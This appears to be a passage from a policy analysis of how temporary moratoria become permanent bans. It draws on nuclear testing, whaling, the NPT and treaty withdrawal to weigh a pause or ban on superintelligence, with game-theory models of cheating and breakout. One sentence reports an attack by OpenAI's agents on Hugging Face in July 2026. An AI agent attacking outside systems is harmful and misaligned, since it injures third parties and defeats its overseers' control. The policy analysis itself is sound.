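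The negotiators spent much of the next three years on verification. Explosions in the air were fairly easy to detect, but small underground tests were hard to distinguish from earthquakes, and the negotiators couldn't agree on how many inspections to allow. At the end of 1959 Eisenhower declared the United States free to test again, although it didn't. The Soviet Union resumed testing on 1 September 1961 and exploded the largest bomb in history that October. It had clearly prepared during the talks. President Kennedy said the following March that the United States would never again offer an "uninspected moratorium".

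The Cuban missile crisis made the United States and the Soviet Union keener on an agreement, and in August 1963 they and Britain signed a treaty that permanently banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They left out underground tests because they couldn't agree on how to verify a ban on them. Public alarm about fallout had been the main pressure for a ban, and testing underground avoided most fallout while letting weapons development continue. The moratorium had covered every kind of test, but the treaty made it permanent only for those that the three countries could replace with underground tests.

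The 1992 moratorium on US nuclear testing started in Congress, where Senators Mark Hatfield, James Exon and George Mitchell sponsored a nine-month halt. After that, the government could carry out up to 15 more tests before stopping for good in September 1996, unless another country was still testing. President Clinton never used that allowance and instead extended the halt several times while diplomats negotiated the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. The government also built a programme of computer simulations and laboratory experiments to check its ageing warheads without exploding them.

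Countries began signing the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in September 1996, but it cannot enter into force until 44 named states ratify it. The US Senate rejected it in 1999 by 51 votes to 48, and China has signed but not ratified it. The treaty was still not in force at the end of 2025. By then, the US pause on explosive nuclear tests, originally set for nine months, had lasted 33 years, although Trump had called for testing to resume.

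| Moratorium | Stated end | Pressure to resume | Alternative to the halted activity | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radioactive waste at sea, 1983 | Completion of an expert review | Moderate, from a few governments | Disposal on land | Permanent ban in 1993 |
| Whaling, adopted 1982 | None, but a review by 1990 | Strong in a few countries despite falling demand | Other meat | Still in force |
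| New York fracking, 2008 | Completion of a state review | Weaker as gas prices fell | Gas from other states | Ban in 2015, in statute from 2020 |
| German nuclear power, 2011 | Three months | Strong, from power companies | Coal, gas, renewables and imports | Phase-out law in 2011 |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Better knowledge of hazards or containment | Strong, from scientists | None for much of the work | Lifted in 1975, with safety rules |
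| Gain-of-function funding, 2014 | Adoption of a new policy | Strong, from a small research field | Disputed | Lifted in 2017, with case-by-case review |
| Nuclear tests, 1958 | One year, renewable | Strong, from armed forces and weapons laboratories | Underground tests, but the halt covered those too | Broken in 1961, partial ban in 1963 |
| US nuclear tests, 1992 | Nine months | Moderate, from weapons laboratories | Simulations and laboratory experiments | Repeatedly extended, treaty not in force |

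### What made a pause permanent?

Weak commercial demand helps explain why the pauses in New York and on whaling lasted. It doesn't explain why Germany's did, since power companies there lost profitable plants. It would also have predicted that the research pauses would last, because recombinant DNA had hardly any commercial value in 1974 and dangerous flu experiments have little even now. Both pauses ended because the researchers wanted to continue and the officials who funded them agreed. Pressure from an organised group with access to the decision-makers mattered more than commercial demand.

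The availability of substitutes explains the cases better. In all four pauses that turned into lasting bans, people could get electricity, gas, food or waste disposal in some other way. Substitutes also explain why the 1963 treaty covered only some tests. Gain-of-function research is a partial counterexample, because officials lifted the pause even though critics could point to alternatives. A long pause can also create the substitute that later makes a ban acceptable. Governments that had stopped dumping waste at sea had a reason to build storage on land, and by 1993 most of them no longer needed to dump at sea.

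A pause seems to become a ban only if some body has the power to convert it, since each pause that became a ban had such a body. The three governments that stopped nuclear testing in 1958 had none, so they needed a treaty, and they failed to conclude one before the Soviet Union resumed testing. But a body with this power may choose not to use it, as the US government did in 2017 when it could have permanently ended gain-of-function funding.

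Who sits on that body matters a good deal. Most members of the London Convention did not dump radioactive waste, and by 1982 most members of the whaling commission did not hunt whales, so they could vote for a ban without giving up much. The NIH, by contrast, existed to fund medical research. The voting rule matters too. Once the whaling commission had set catches at zero, supporters of the ban needed only a little more than a quarter of the votes to keep them there.

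New evidence of harm is the weakest explanation for why some pauses become permanent and others end. The reviews of sea dumping found no significant danger, German engineers found no reason to close every reactor at once, and the whaling commission's scientists worked out how to permit limited hunting. The gain-of-function assessment did identify a serious danger, but that pause still ended. Alarming events had more influence than studies. Fukushima prompted the German moratorium, and Russia's dumping intensified the debate in London a month before the vote. Both events strengthened a side that already had considerable support.

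When evidence was inconclusive, the outcome often depended on who had the burden of proof. After 1985, supporters of dumping had to show that it was harmless. Zucker likewise refused to recommend fracking because he was unsure of the risks. Berg's group set an easier condition for recombinant DNA research, which could resume once scientists had adequate containment, even if they couldn't prove that nothing would go wrong.

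### How far can eight cases be trusted?

These moratoria are not a random sample, because people more readily remember a pause that grew into a ban, or one that a rival dramatically broke, than one that expired unnoticed. If lasting pauses were three times as likely to be remembered as those that ended, and half of the remembered pauses lasted, only a quarter of all pauses would have lasted. The count also depends on definitions. A strict definition might exclude whaling, since that moratorium is formally still under review, while a looser one might include the 1992 test moratorium.

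Governments are also more likely to pause an activity when its defenders are weak or a recent accident has discredited it, and the same conditions make a permanent ban easier later. The pauses that became permanent may therefore have done so because the industries were already unpopular, rather than because a pause makes a ban more likely. Testing this would require comparing similar industries that did and did not face a pause, and the eight cases are too different from one another to allow that.

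### Which of these causes are present for AI?

Commercial demand for AI is far stronger than it was for whale meat or sea dumping, and governments want AI for military purposes, as they wanted nuclear tests. Companies and governments would therefore press hard to end a pause on all frontier development. Many of the AI researchers who support slowing down also expect to go back to work afterwards, as Berg's group did.

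Whether a substitute exists depends on what lawmakers halt. If they stop only superintelligence, companies can keep selling less capable systems, much as the nuclear powers moved their tests underground. A pause on every new frontier model would leave companies with only the models they already have. The narrower halt would therefore have a better chance of becoming permanent, though less capable systems may not satisfy a company or government that wants superintelligence to overtake its rivals.

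Congress could turn an American pause into a ban, but no international body has comparable authority over AI. Most countries have no leading AI developer and might vote for a ban as readily as Nauru voted against dumping. But the United States and China would give up the most, and a majority of other countries could not easily make them comply. British seamen could stop their government's dumping by refusing to crew one ship, but AI workers would probably find it harder to stop a data centre, since a company could replace them or move the work elsewhere.

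Some new evidence of danger has emerged, including the attack that OpenAI's agents carried out on Hugging Face in July 2026. The moratoria suggest that such incidents are more likely to start a pause than to make it permanent. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement requires scientific consensus, which might do more to prolong a pause because it puts the burden of proof on developers, as the London Convention's members put it on countries that wanted to dump waste. Biologists could meet their own condition by working with weakened bacteria in sealed laboratories, but AI developers have no agreed equivalent.

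With that burden of proof, a pause meant to be short could last many years, as Barnett argued, but only if every country able to build superintelligence observed it. A broad pause without that burden of proof would more likely end as the recombinant DNA moratorium did, with new safety rules and a restart. Either kind of pause could also collapse as the 1958 nuclear test moratorium did, if one country prepared in secret and resumed before the others were ready.

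## Does a longer agreement make rivals more willing to sign?

A longer agreement is easier to enforce but can be harder to reach. In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, the political scientist James Fearon (1998) traced both effects to the shadow of the future, which is how much parties weigh later dealings when deciding what to do now. If two states expect to cooperate for decades, each has more to lose by cheating. But each also has more reason to hold out for better terms, because the terms will bind it for longer. For superintelligence, the enforcement advantage may be smaller than the theory suggests, since a country that secretly built it might never face retaliation.

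### How a long future discourages cheating

Theorists usually illustrate the enforcement problem with the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by cheating, no matter what the other does, but both would be better off if neither cheated. Suppose the United States and China agree to stop work on superintelligence. Each gets 3 points for every year both comply and 1 point for every year both cheat. If only one cheats, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, both would cheat if the game lasted a single year.

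Repeating the game can change that. Suppose each country complies until it catches the other cheating, then races for ever. Let δ be the discount factor, the value today of one point next year. Complying for ever is worth 3 / (1 − δ). Cheating brings 5 points once and 1 point in every later year, which is worth 5 + δ / (1 − δ). Complying is at least as good when

δ ≥ (5 − 3) / (5 − 1) = 0.5.

Governments that value next year's points at 90% of this year's would therefore have ample reason to comply.

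A known end date undermines this reasoning. In the last year of a ten-year pause, neither country can lose the other's future compliance by cheating, so both cheat. Because they can foresee this, they have nothing to lose by cheating in the ninth year either, and the same logic applies to every earlier year. Fearon gives this problem little weight, because it can disappear after small changes to the game, such as making the players unsure which round is the last. Real countries also go on trading and negotiating after a pause ends. A country that cheats in the final month gains only a month's head start, though in a close race that could matter.

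An agreement without an end date can also lapse, for instance because a new government withdraws. If it has a chance *p* of lapsing each year, the effective discount factor is δ(1 − *p*).

| Yearly chance of lapse | Effective discount factor, if δ is 0.9 | Enough if cheating pays 5? | Enough if cheating pays 50? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | Yes | No |
| 10% | 0.81 | Yes | No |
| 50% | 0.45 | No | No |

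With the original payoffs, both countries still comply if the yearly chance of the agreement lapsing is at most about 44%. Compliance depends on how long they expect the agreement to last, regardless of its stated length. A ten-year pause that both countries expected to renew could deter cheating better than a permanent ban that either might abandon under its next leader.

In the last column, the prize for cheating is 50 instead of 5, which raises the required discount factor to 47/49, or about 0.96. At a discount factor of 0.9, even a treaty certain to last forever would fail.

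The example also assumes that the victim can retaliate. It might not be able to after a successful *breakout*, in which a party rushes to acquire the forbidden capability, either in secret or after leaving an agreement. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) assumes that one side would eventually win an unrestrained AI race and secure a dominant position, unless a catastrophe harmed both sides first. Fearon noticed a similar problem in civil wars, where a faction that gains power can cheat once and leave its opponents too weak to punish it.

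Suppose that a breakout succeeds with probability *q* and then pays *V* points every year for ever, while a failed one leaves both countries racing for 1 point a year. Cheating is then better than complying when

*qV* + (1 − *q*) > 3.

The discount factor has dropped out, so placing more weight on future payoffs no longer deters cheating. If *V* is 5, cheating is worthwhile only if the chance of success is above 50%. If *V* is 50, a chance of just over 4% is enough. Inspectors could still deter cheating by making success less likely. A country could also be deterred if it believed it would lose control of whatever it built.

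### Why a long future can delay a deal

States have to choose an agreement before they can enforce one. Fearon models this stage as a war of attrition, in which two states prefer different deals and each waits for the other to give in. Neither gets the benefits of cooperation while they wait. The more they value the future, the more they stand to gain by outlasting the other side, and the less it matters to them whether cooperation starts this year or next.

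In one of Fearon's examples, each state gains 20% more from its preferred deal than from the other state's, and leaders discount the future by 10% a year. In the slowest outcome the model allows, the states take a year on average to agree and have about a 63% chance of agreeing within a year. If leaders discounted the future by 5% a year, his formula would give an average wait of two years and a 39% chance of agreement within the first year.

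The historical evidence fits this argument only loosely. Fearon contrasts border disputes such as the one between Russia and Japan over the Kuril Islands, which can last for generations, with deals to support a currency, which governments often reach quickly. But people also feel much more strongly about territory than about exchange rates, so the length of the agreement may not explain the difference. His Cold War evidence is more direct. In 1955 the American secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, wrote that the Soviet economy could not match American military output indefinitely and that the United States should not give up its bargaining power for little in return. An American government that expected China to run short of advanced chips could reason the same way about AI.

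Fearon also expects states to settle faster when the benefits of cooperation will end on a fixed date, because haggling uses up the time they have to enjoy them. That is a point in favour of a pause until 2040 over a permanent ban. It does not apply to a pause of ten years from signature, because delay would postpone the ten years without shortening them. In his model, each state would hold out over such a pause just as long as it would over a permanent deal.

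This holds only if nothing else changes during the talks, and a company might build superintelligence before the talks end. That possibility would put pressure on negotiators of either a ban or a pause, but nobody knows when it might happen. Trade negotiators have often ignored deadlines they did not believe in. In the Kennedy Round, which ended in 1967, they made the decisive concessions only when the American delegation's authority from Congress was about to expire.

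A short pause also loses some of its advantage if both sides expect to renew it on similar terms. Fearon notes that repeated bargaining creates precedents. Each country would have reason to bargain over a six-month pause as if its terms would last twenty years.

An important limitation of his model is that the states can choose between only two deals. In standard models, bargainers who can propose any compromise and know each other's interests agree immediately, however much they value the future. Long delays do occur in some models where each side is unsure what the other would accept. Negotiations over AI would probably be closer to this case, because governments and companies keep secret much of what they know about their best systems.

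### What the leader and the laggard would each want

Rivals would dispute the length of a halt, among other terms, because it affects the leading country and the trailing country differently. A leader can pause alone only for less time than its lead, so *Pause For Thought* puts the ideal Western pause at 1.9999 years if China were two years behind.

A lead may last longer than it first appears. Li Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, modelled a follower that is six months behind and at first gets 81% of its progress from knowledge that spreads from the leader. If the leader stops, the follower has less to copy as it closes the gap, so it takes 12 months to catch up, and the leader could pause alone for almost a year without losing its lead. These numbers are illustrative and don't measure China's position.

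Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes about this in a personal capacity, points out that an agreement could freeze every country's AI capabilities at their current level or give those behind time to catch up. The leading country should prefer the freeze. A country that was behind might refuse to sign a deal that kept it there permanently, and demand the right to develop its systems up to the same limit as the leader's.

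The country ahead in AI leads both in the kinds of AI that a permanent ban would leave legal and in the race to superintelligence. The ban would make its lead in the race worthless. It would keep its lead in legal AI if the ban froze every country in place, but would eventually lose it if others could develop up to a common limit. A country confident of winning the race should therefore prefer a short freeze, while one that expects to lose should prefer a permanent ban. A country that is behind but thinks it could catch up and then win would want a long pause. But a country that already dominates the world economically and militarily might welcome a permanent ban even if it led in AI, because superintelligence is one of the few things that could displace it.

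A temporary pause also creates a problem that a permanent ban partly avoids. States sometimes refuse a mutually beneficial deal because one side fears that the other will grow stronger under it and later exploit that strength. Fearon calls this the relative-gains problem. If China caught up during a ten-year pause, it could not credibly promise to hold back afterward. The United States could not rely much on threatening retaliation, because the shift in power would have made its retaliation weaker. A permanent ban has no scheduled restart, but a country could still catch up under it and then withdraw.

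How an agreement ends could matter as much as its length. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) compares a fixed time limit with other conditions for ending an agreement, including an absence of AI-related incidents and the creation of a global AI development project. A laggard would probably like the global project because it could learn the leader's methods by taking part, and the leader would probably dislike it for the same reason.

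A conditional prohibition has a similar drawback for the leader, because whoever certified a system as safe might need to see how it worked. Carlsmith expects the United States to assume that anything it showed to an international body with Chinese staff would leak to China. If reviewers needed full access, the leader might have to give up its lead in algorithms to get permission to restart. A permanent ban requires no such review, so rivals could accept it more easily in this respect. But Carlsmith thinks governments are less likely to adopt a halt without a serious plan for resuming development.

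### The 2026 model of a moratorium

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) dispute many critics' assumption that racing is always in a country's interest. They model a game in which two states, a frontrunner and a laggard, each choose whether to race or pause. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors have positions at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition.

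Winning the race safely is worth 1 point. A state whose rival wins safely gets 1 − *W*, where *W* is the size of the winner's advantage. If the winner loses control of its superintelligence, each state loses *C* points. Roussel and colleagues assume that a winner that raced has a 15% chance of losing control, while one that paused has none. Racing against a rival that pauses improves a state's chance of winning. If its chance is *P* when both make the same choice, it should pause alongside a pausing rival when

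*C* ≥ (*W* / 0.15) × (1 − e^(−0.15/σ)) × (1 − *P*) − 1.

The symbol σ stands for uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. When σ is small, the more capable state is almost certain to win. The table uses the paper's formulas for a winner-take-all contest (*W* = 1) with σ = 0.1.

| Choice | Minimum *C* if the states are equal | Minimum *C* if the frontrunner has an 88% chance |
|---|---|---|
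| Frontrunner pauses if the laggard pauses | 1.6 | Any |
| Laggard pauses if the frontrunner pauses | 1.6 | 3.6 |
| Frontrunner pauses even if the laggard races | 8.9 | 1.4 |
| Laggard pauses even if the frontrunner races | 8.9 | 16.4 |

If the states are equal and *C* is below 1.6, both race. Between 1.6 and 8.9, each will pause if it trusts the other to pause. Above 8.9, each will pause regardless. A clear lead makes the frontrunner more willing to pause and the laggard less willing. With the lead in the table, the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races when *C* is between 1.4 and 3.6. Above 3.6, a mutual pause is the only stable outcome.

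A smaller winner's advantage or greater uncertainty makes a moratorium easier to sustain. Between equal states, reducing *W* to 0.7 or raising σ to 0.2 cuts the first threshold from 1.6 to about 0.8. Roussel and colleagues also argue that governments increasingly see a loss of control as damaging. They cite open letters, polls, the 2023 AI safety summit in Britain and the government institutes that followed it. Little of this evidence shows how China's leaders judge the danger.

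The model does not include the length of an agreement. It has a single round, so it does not distinguish a two-year pause from a twenty-year one. It also does not cover a permanent ban, because a pause in the model is a temporary halt that makes development safe, and one side still wins the race even if both pause. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that a game played over time would be more realistic. They expect that a state in such a game would pause until it valued further safety work less than getting ahead of its rival.

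A simple extension shows why a permanent ban would divide the two states. Suppose each state values a world without superintelligence at some number between 0 and 1. With the lead in the table, a mutual pause is worth 0.88 to the frontrunner and 0.12 to the laggard, their respective chances of winning afterwards. The frontrunner would therefore prefer a ban only if it valued a world without superintelligence at more than 0.88, while the laggard would prefer one at any value above 0.12.

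The model's most generous assumption, that pausing removes all danger, also depends on how long the pause lasts. Carlsmith gives an example in which the risk of extinction is 50% if your country rushes ahead alone, 60% if only its rival does and 10% if neither does. If the rival holds back, rushing adds 40 percentage points of risk, so holding back can be the better choice even without a treaty. But restraint could reduce the risk to 10% only if it lasted long enough for safety research to succeed, and six months would probably not be enough. Countries may therefore have more reason to sign a longer halt.

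### Does verification favour a long agreement?

Inspection has a large initial cost, which is easier to justify under a long agreement. Suppose an inspection system takes two years and $20 billion to build, then costs $2 billion a year to run. A six-month pause would end long before the system was ready. A ten-year agreement would allow eight years of inspection for $36 billion, or $4.5 billion per year of inspection. A 50-year agreement would allow 48 years of inspection at about $2.4 billion per year.

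Governments that wanted a short pause could limit it to activities they can already check, as the nuclear powers did when they left underground tests out of the 1963 treaty. Fearon notes that satellites later let the superpowers check compliance with missile limits. Governments could also build an AI inspection system before a pause began, which would remove much of the long agreement's advantage.

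Inspections would also get harder the longer a halt lasted. Carlsmith cites an estimate that better algorithms halve the computation needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a secret project with 10% of a paused leader's computing power could match the leader in a little over two years, and one with 1% could do so in about four and a half. After ten years, training a model that now takes 10^25 operations would take about 3 × 10^20, which a single H100 chip could perform in about nine days. Progress would probably slow during a halt because researchers would have less computing power for experiments, but inspectors would still have to search for smaller and smaller projects. Carlsmith thinks a large coalition could be reasonably confident of preventing the most dangerous development for at least a few years, but he is much more doubtful about decades.

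In Gan's model, a pause also becomes harder to sustain the longer it lasts. Both countries stop improving their AI but keep adding chips, so their total computing power doubles every six months, and a country that cheats later can advance faster. At the beginning of the pause, the follower would need 12 months of secret work to reach the leader's level. After two years it would need only 5.74 months, which leaves the leader less time to respond. The monitoring needed to deter cheating therefore grows until it costs more than one of the countries gains from cooperating.

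In Gan's main example, cooperation stops being worthwhile after 18.9 months. Verified safety research by both countries extends the limit to 25.5 months, and halving the cost of monitoring extends it to 31.8. If monitoring costs twice as much, cooperation isn't worthwhile even at the start. Gan's payoffs are assumptions, so these limits are not forecasts. Under the AI Futures Project's plan, the United States and China would pause AI at the level of top human experts in 2035 and restart in 2040, so cooperation would need to last 60 months. A treaty that also stopped both countries from adding chips should last longer, but they would give up more by signing it.

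Long inspections may also expose more secrets. When the American envoy Averell Harriman denied that the United States would use nuclear inspections for spying, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev compared inspectors to a mouse in a room with a piece of cheese. An AI inspector who stayed for decades would have many more chances to spy than one who stayed for six months.

Doubts about verification can prevent serious negotiations. Fearon argues that states have no reason to bargain seriously over a deal they don't expect to be able to enforce, and he thinks American officials in the 1950s used arms talks mainly to win over public opinion. If the United States and China believed they could monitor each other's AI for five years but not for fifty, they might bargain seriously over a pause while using talks on a permanent ban for propaganda.

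## How do arms control treaties handle duration, withdrawal and extension?

Arms control negotiators usually agree on how long a treaty will last at first, when its members will review it, how a member can leave, and what happens if nobody acts. A treaty of unlimited duration can still end abruptly if it is easy to leave, and the United States has left several such treaties since 2002. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which has 191 parties, started with a 25-year term and became permanent only in 1995.

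### Why the Non-Proliferation Treaty began with a fixed term

The NPT let the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China keep their nuclear weapons, because they had tested them before 1967. Every other member promised not to acquire any and to let inspectors check its civil nuclear programme. In return, those members kept the right to use nuclear energy, and all members promised to pursue negotiations on disarmament.

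In 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union proposed a nuclear non-proliferation treaty of unlimited duration, but several states without nuclear weapons objected. Their promise would bind them immediately, while the nuclear powers' promise to negotiate had no deadline. West Germany and Italy feared that inspections would put their nuclear industries at a disadvantage. Both also depended on American protection and could not be sure that it would last as long as the treaty. Switzerland doubted that a state should bind itself forever in such a fast-changing field. Italy suggested a fixed term that would renew automatically for every government that had not given notice.

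In January 1968 the superpowers compromised on an initial term of 25 years. Under Article X of the final treaty, which took effect in 1970, the members would then meet and decide by majority vote whether to continue it indefinitely or extend it for "an additional fixed period or periods".

This gave the doubters less than a sunset clause would have, because both choices were extensions and the text did not list ending the treaty as an option. But the doubters also gained regular review conferences and the right to withdraw on three months' notice. To withdraw, a member had to decide that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject had jeopardised its supreme interests, and explain those events to the other members and the UN Security Council.

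The first term also gave the doubters time to learn whether the treaty would harm them. By 1995 Germany and Italy had lived with inspections for about two decades, and far fewer countries had nuclear weapons than people had feared in the 1960s. Both governments supported making the treaty permanent.

### The bargain of 1995

When members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty met in New York in April 1995, the nuclear powers wanted to extend it indefinitely. Indonesia and several other states preferred a series of 25-year terms, because each renewal would give them a chance to demand progress on disarmament. Canada collected more than 100 sponsors for the indefinite extension, a clear majority of the treaty's 178 or so members.

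Supporters could have won a vote, but a large, resentful minority might have weakened the treaty. The conference's president, Jayantha Dhanapala of Sri Lanka, sought a decision that nobody would formally oppose. South Africa, which had dismantled its own nuclear weapons, proposed pairing the extension with disarmament principles and a stronger review process. Members agreed to aim for a treaty by 1996 banning all nuclear tests, negotiations to stop producing material for bombs, and further cuts in nuclear arsenals. Arab states also obtained a resolution calling for a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. With these commitments in place, the conference extended the treaty indefinitely on 11 May without a vote.

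The nuclear powers kept only part of the bargain. The United States and Russia made large cuts to their arsenals, but the test ban treaty is not in force, there is no treaty banning the production of bomb material, and the Middle East still has no nuclear-weapon-free zone. Disagreement over that zone was one reason the 2015 review conference failed. The states that had wanted 25-year terms could complain at these conferences, but they could no longer threaten to withhold an extension.

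They may not have given up much, though, because their threat to withhold renewal was never very credible. If the NPT had lapsed, many of them would have had to worry about a neighbour building a bomb. Countries without leading AI companies would be in a similar position under a temporary superintelligence treaty. They could threaten not to renew it unless they got a share of AI's benefits, but this would work only if they convinced the leading countries that they would rather risk superintelligence than back down.

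### North Korea's withdrawal

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985. In March 1993 it gave notice that it would leave, citing inspectors' demand for access to two suspected nuclear waste sites and joint military exercises by the United States and South Korea. After talks with the United States, it suspended the notice in June, one day before its withdrawal would have taken effect. The following year it agreed to freeze its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and two power reactors.

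That agreement collapsed in late 2002, after American officials accused North Korea of running a secret programme to enrich uranium. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December. On 10 January 2003 it announced that its withdrawal would take effect the next day, because it had already served all but one day of its notice period in 1993. Other members disputed this but never formally settled whether it had left. North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon in October 2006.

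The notice period worked fairly well in 1993, when diplomats used it to negotiate with North Korea, but in 2003 it gave them only a day. While still a member of the treaty, North Korea had also produced the fuel from which it extracted plutonium. A country could likewise build data centres under an AI treaty, then withdraw and keep them. Scher and colleagues point out that the Security Council imposed sanctions after the 2006 nuclear test even though North Korea had left the treaty, but they acknowledge that the sanctions did not stop its programme.

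### Treaties that expired and treaties that states left

New START, signed in 2010, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. It had a ten-year term, which the two governments could extend by up to five years. They extended it in early 2021, two days before it was due to expire. Russia suspended its participation in 2023 but said it would respect the limits. In September 2025 President Putin offered to observe them for a further year if the United States did the same. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 without a successor. Its text did not provide for a second extension, so keeping it in force would have required an amendment or a new treaty.

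The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 restricted defences against long-range missiles and had no end date. In December 2001 President George W. Bush gave the required six months' notice of withdrawal. He argued that the United States needed defences against terrorists and hostile states that might acquire missiles, and did not accuse Russia of breaking the treaty.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, also of unlimited duration, banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The United States gave six months' notice of withdrawal in February 2019, saying that Russia had deployed a banned missile, which Russia denied. American officials had also complained that the treaty did not bind China. The withdrawal took effect on 2 August. Sixteen days later the United States tested a missile of a type the treaty had banned, which suggests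 that it had used the notice period to prepare.

Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice in the summer of 2025 that they were leaving the 1997 convention banning anti-personnel landmines, citing the military threat from Russia. Their withdrawals took effect between December 2025 and February 2026. The convention requires six months' notice, but a country at war when the notice runs out remains bound until the war ends. Ukraine therefore could not leave in the same way, and announced instead that it was suspending the convention. The convention does not provide for suspension, and several other members objected.

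| Treaty | Duration | Notice to withdraw | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPT | 25 years, then indefinite | Three months | Made permanent in 1995, North Korea announced its exit in 2003 |
| ABM Treaty | Unlimited | Six months | United States left in 2002 |
| INF Treaty | Unlimited | Six months | United States left in 2019 |
| New START | Ten years, extendable by up to five | Three months | Expired in 2026 |
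| Landmine convention | Unlimited | Six months, longer in wartime | Five European states left in 2025–26 |

The ABM and INF treaties each lasted about 30 years, twice as long as New START. Three treaties are too few to show that treaties without an expiry date usually last longer, but an expiry date makes it easier for a government to let an agreement end. Bush and Trump had to announce their withdrawals from the ABM and INF treaties and give reasons, whereas New START would have lapsed even if both governments had said nothing.

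American presidents can also leave a treaty more easily than they can join one. The Senate approved the ABM Treaty by 88 votes to 2 and the INF Treaty by 93 to 5, but Bush withdrew from the first and Trump from the second without seeking its approval. A permanent superintelligence ban would therefore be less secure in a treaty than in a statute, which a president cannot repeal alone. Supporters could ask Congress to write the ban into domestic law as well, so it would still bind American companies if a president left the treaty.

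### Why governments choose fixed terms

Koremenos (2020) found in *The Continent of International Law* that most treaties have a finite term. The book uses a random sample of agreements registered with the United Nations on economics, the environment, human rights and security. Just over half of the environmental agreements had a finite term, as did more than 80% of the economic ones. About 70% of the sample had a withdrawal clause, and 19% had an escape clause, which lets a member set aside some obligations without leaving.

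These figures are surprising if a government gains credibility by binding itself, because it should then prefer the longest possible commitment. *Contracting around International Uncertainty* (Koremenos, 2005) presents a formal model in which a fixed term works as insurance. A government may refuse to sign a permanent agreement if it fears that events will turn a good deal into a bad one, but a finite term lets it limit its losses and renegotiate later. The model predicts that governments will choose finite terms more often when they are uncertain about the future and averse to risk, and less often when renegotiating is burdensome. A random sample of agreements on the same four subjects supported all three predictions.

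Koremenos (2019) argues that under common conditions, a finite term is what makes a commitment credible. A promise to stop AI development for ten years may be more believable than a promise to stop it forever, because other governments can imagine the permanent promise becoming intolerable. Finite terms may also speed up negotiations, as Fearon's model suggests. *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?* (2014) found that agreements without a finite term took twice as long to negotiate.

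Koremenos's insurance argument implies that governments should want a finite term for an AI treaty, because they do not know how soon superintelligence could arrive, who would build it first or whether anyone could control it. But her model is about deals whose terms a government may come to regret, and a trade agreement that lapses can usually be replaced. If a lapse allowed somebody to build an uncontrollable system, nobody could renegotiate. A cautious government might therefore want insurance against the treaty ending as much as against being bound by it.

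A treaty with a first term followed by a choice between extensions, like the NPT, offers some of the advantages of both a temporary pause and a permanent ban. Hesitant governments would know that they could reconsider the treaty's length on a set date. Supporters would not have to win a vote on whether the treaty should exist, though they would still need a majority for one of the extensions.

### How difficult should it be to leave?

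*Exiting Treaties* (Helfer, 2005) describes an exit clause as a form of insurance. Easy exit encourages more governments to join a treaty and accept deeper commitments, but it also lets them leave when compliance becomes inconvenient. Members who fear that others will leave have less reason to invest in the treaty themselves. A strict exit clause reduces these risks, but it may prevent agreement or push a government that wants to leave into breaking the rules.

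Helfer counted 1,547 withdrawals from multilateral treaties registered with the United Nations between 1945 and 2004, compared with 32,021 ratifications, or about one withdrawal for every 21 ratifications. Of 5,416 multilateral treaties concluded after 1945, members had left only 191, or 3.5%. Withdrawal is therefore rare among multilateral treaties in general, but these figures are weak evidence about arms control. They count a government abandoning an obsolete shipping agreement the same as North Korea leaving the NPT, and they exclude treaties between two countries, such as the ABM Treaty.

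Withdrawals also tend to cluster. Helfer inferred from the totals that a few treaties turn out badly for many members, which then leave as a group. The 2025 withdrawals from the landmine treaty fit that pattern, because Russia's invasion of Ukraine gave all of its neighbours reason to reconsider the treaty at about the same time. News that one country was close to superintelligence could likewise lead many members to leave an AI treaty at once.

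Most exit clauses let a government leave a treaty without giving a reason. Arms control treaties often require one, but Helfer observes that they let the departing state judge whether its reasons qualify. No court decided whether the threats Bush cited were "extraordinary events". Having to give reasons can embarrass a government with a weak excuse, but it cannot keep that government in the treaty.

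Negotiators could also forbid withdrawal for a fixed number of years, or allow it only at set intervals. Helfer found both designs in guides to treaty drafting. An AI treaty of unlimited duration, for example, might bar exit for its first five years. But a legal bar does not stop a determined state from leaving. Indonesia left the United Nations in 1965 although the UN Charter has no exit clause. It returned the next year, but a country that had used its absence to build superintelligence would have much less reason to return.

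A strict clause also keeps out governments that are less serious about complying, which may improve a treaty if the remaining members can cooperate without them. For superintelligence, the reluctant governments could be the most important ones, because a ban without the United States or China would not restrain the biggest companies or the government most likely to cheat.

### What the draft superintelligence agreement proposes

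Scher and colleagues had these precedents in mind when they published their draft agreement in November 2025. Article XV gives it unlimited duration, and they expect the halt to last "potentially decades". They accept that a five-year pause might reduce the danger substantially, but worry that it would be too short, because nobody knows how hard it will be to make superintelligence safe. They would rather start with a long halt, which leaders can shorten, than rely on leaders to extend a short one. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a web page accompanying the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, suggests that a delay of eighty years "might well be enough".

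Scher and colleagues intend their draft agreement to be a conditional prohibition. Their explanation of the draft lists possible conditions for lifting the restrictions, including a research field with years of success in making AI do what people intend, agreement among experts that the methods would work on superintelligence, and strong controls on misuse. But the articles on duration and amendment do not mention these conditions, so the agreement would legally be a permanent ban that members could amend.

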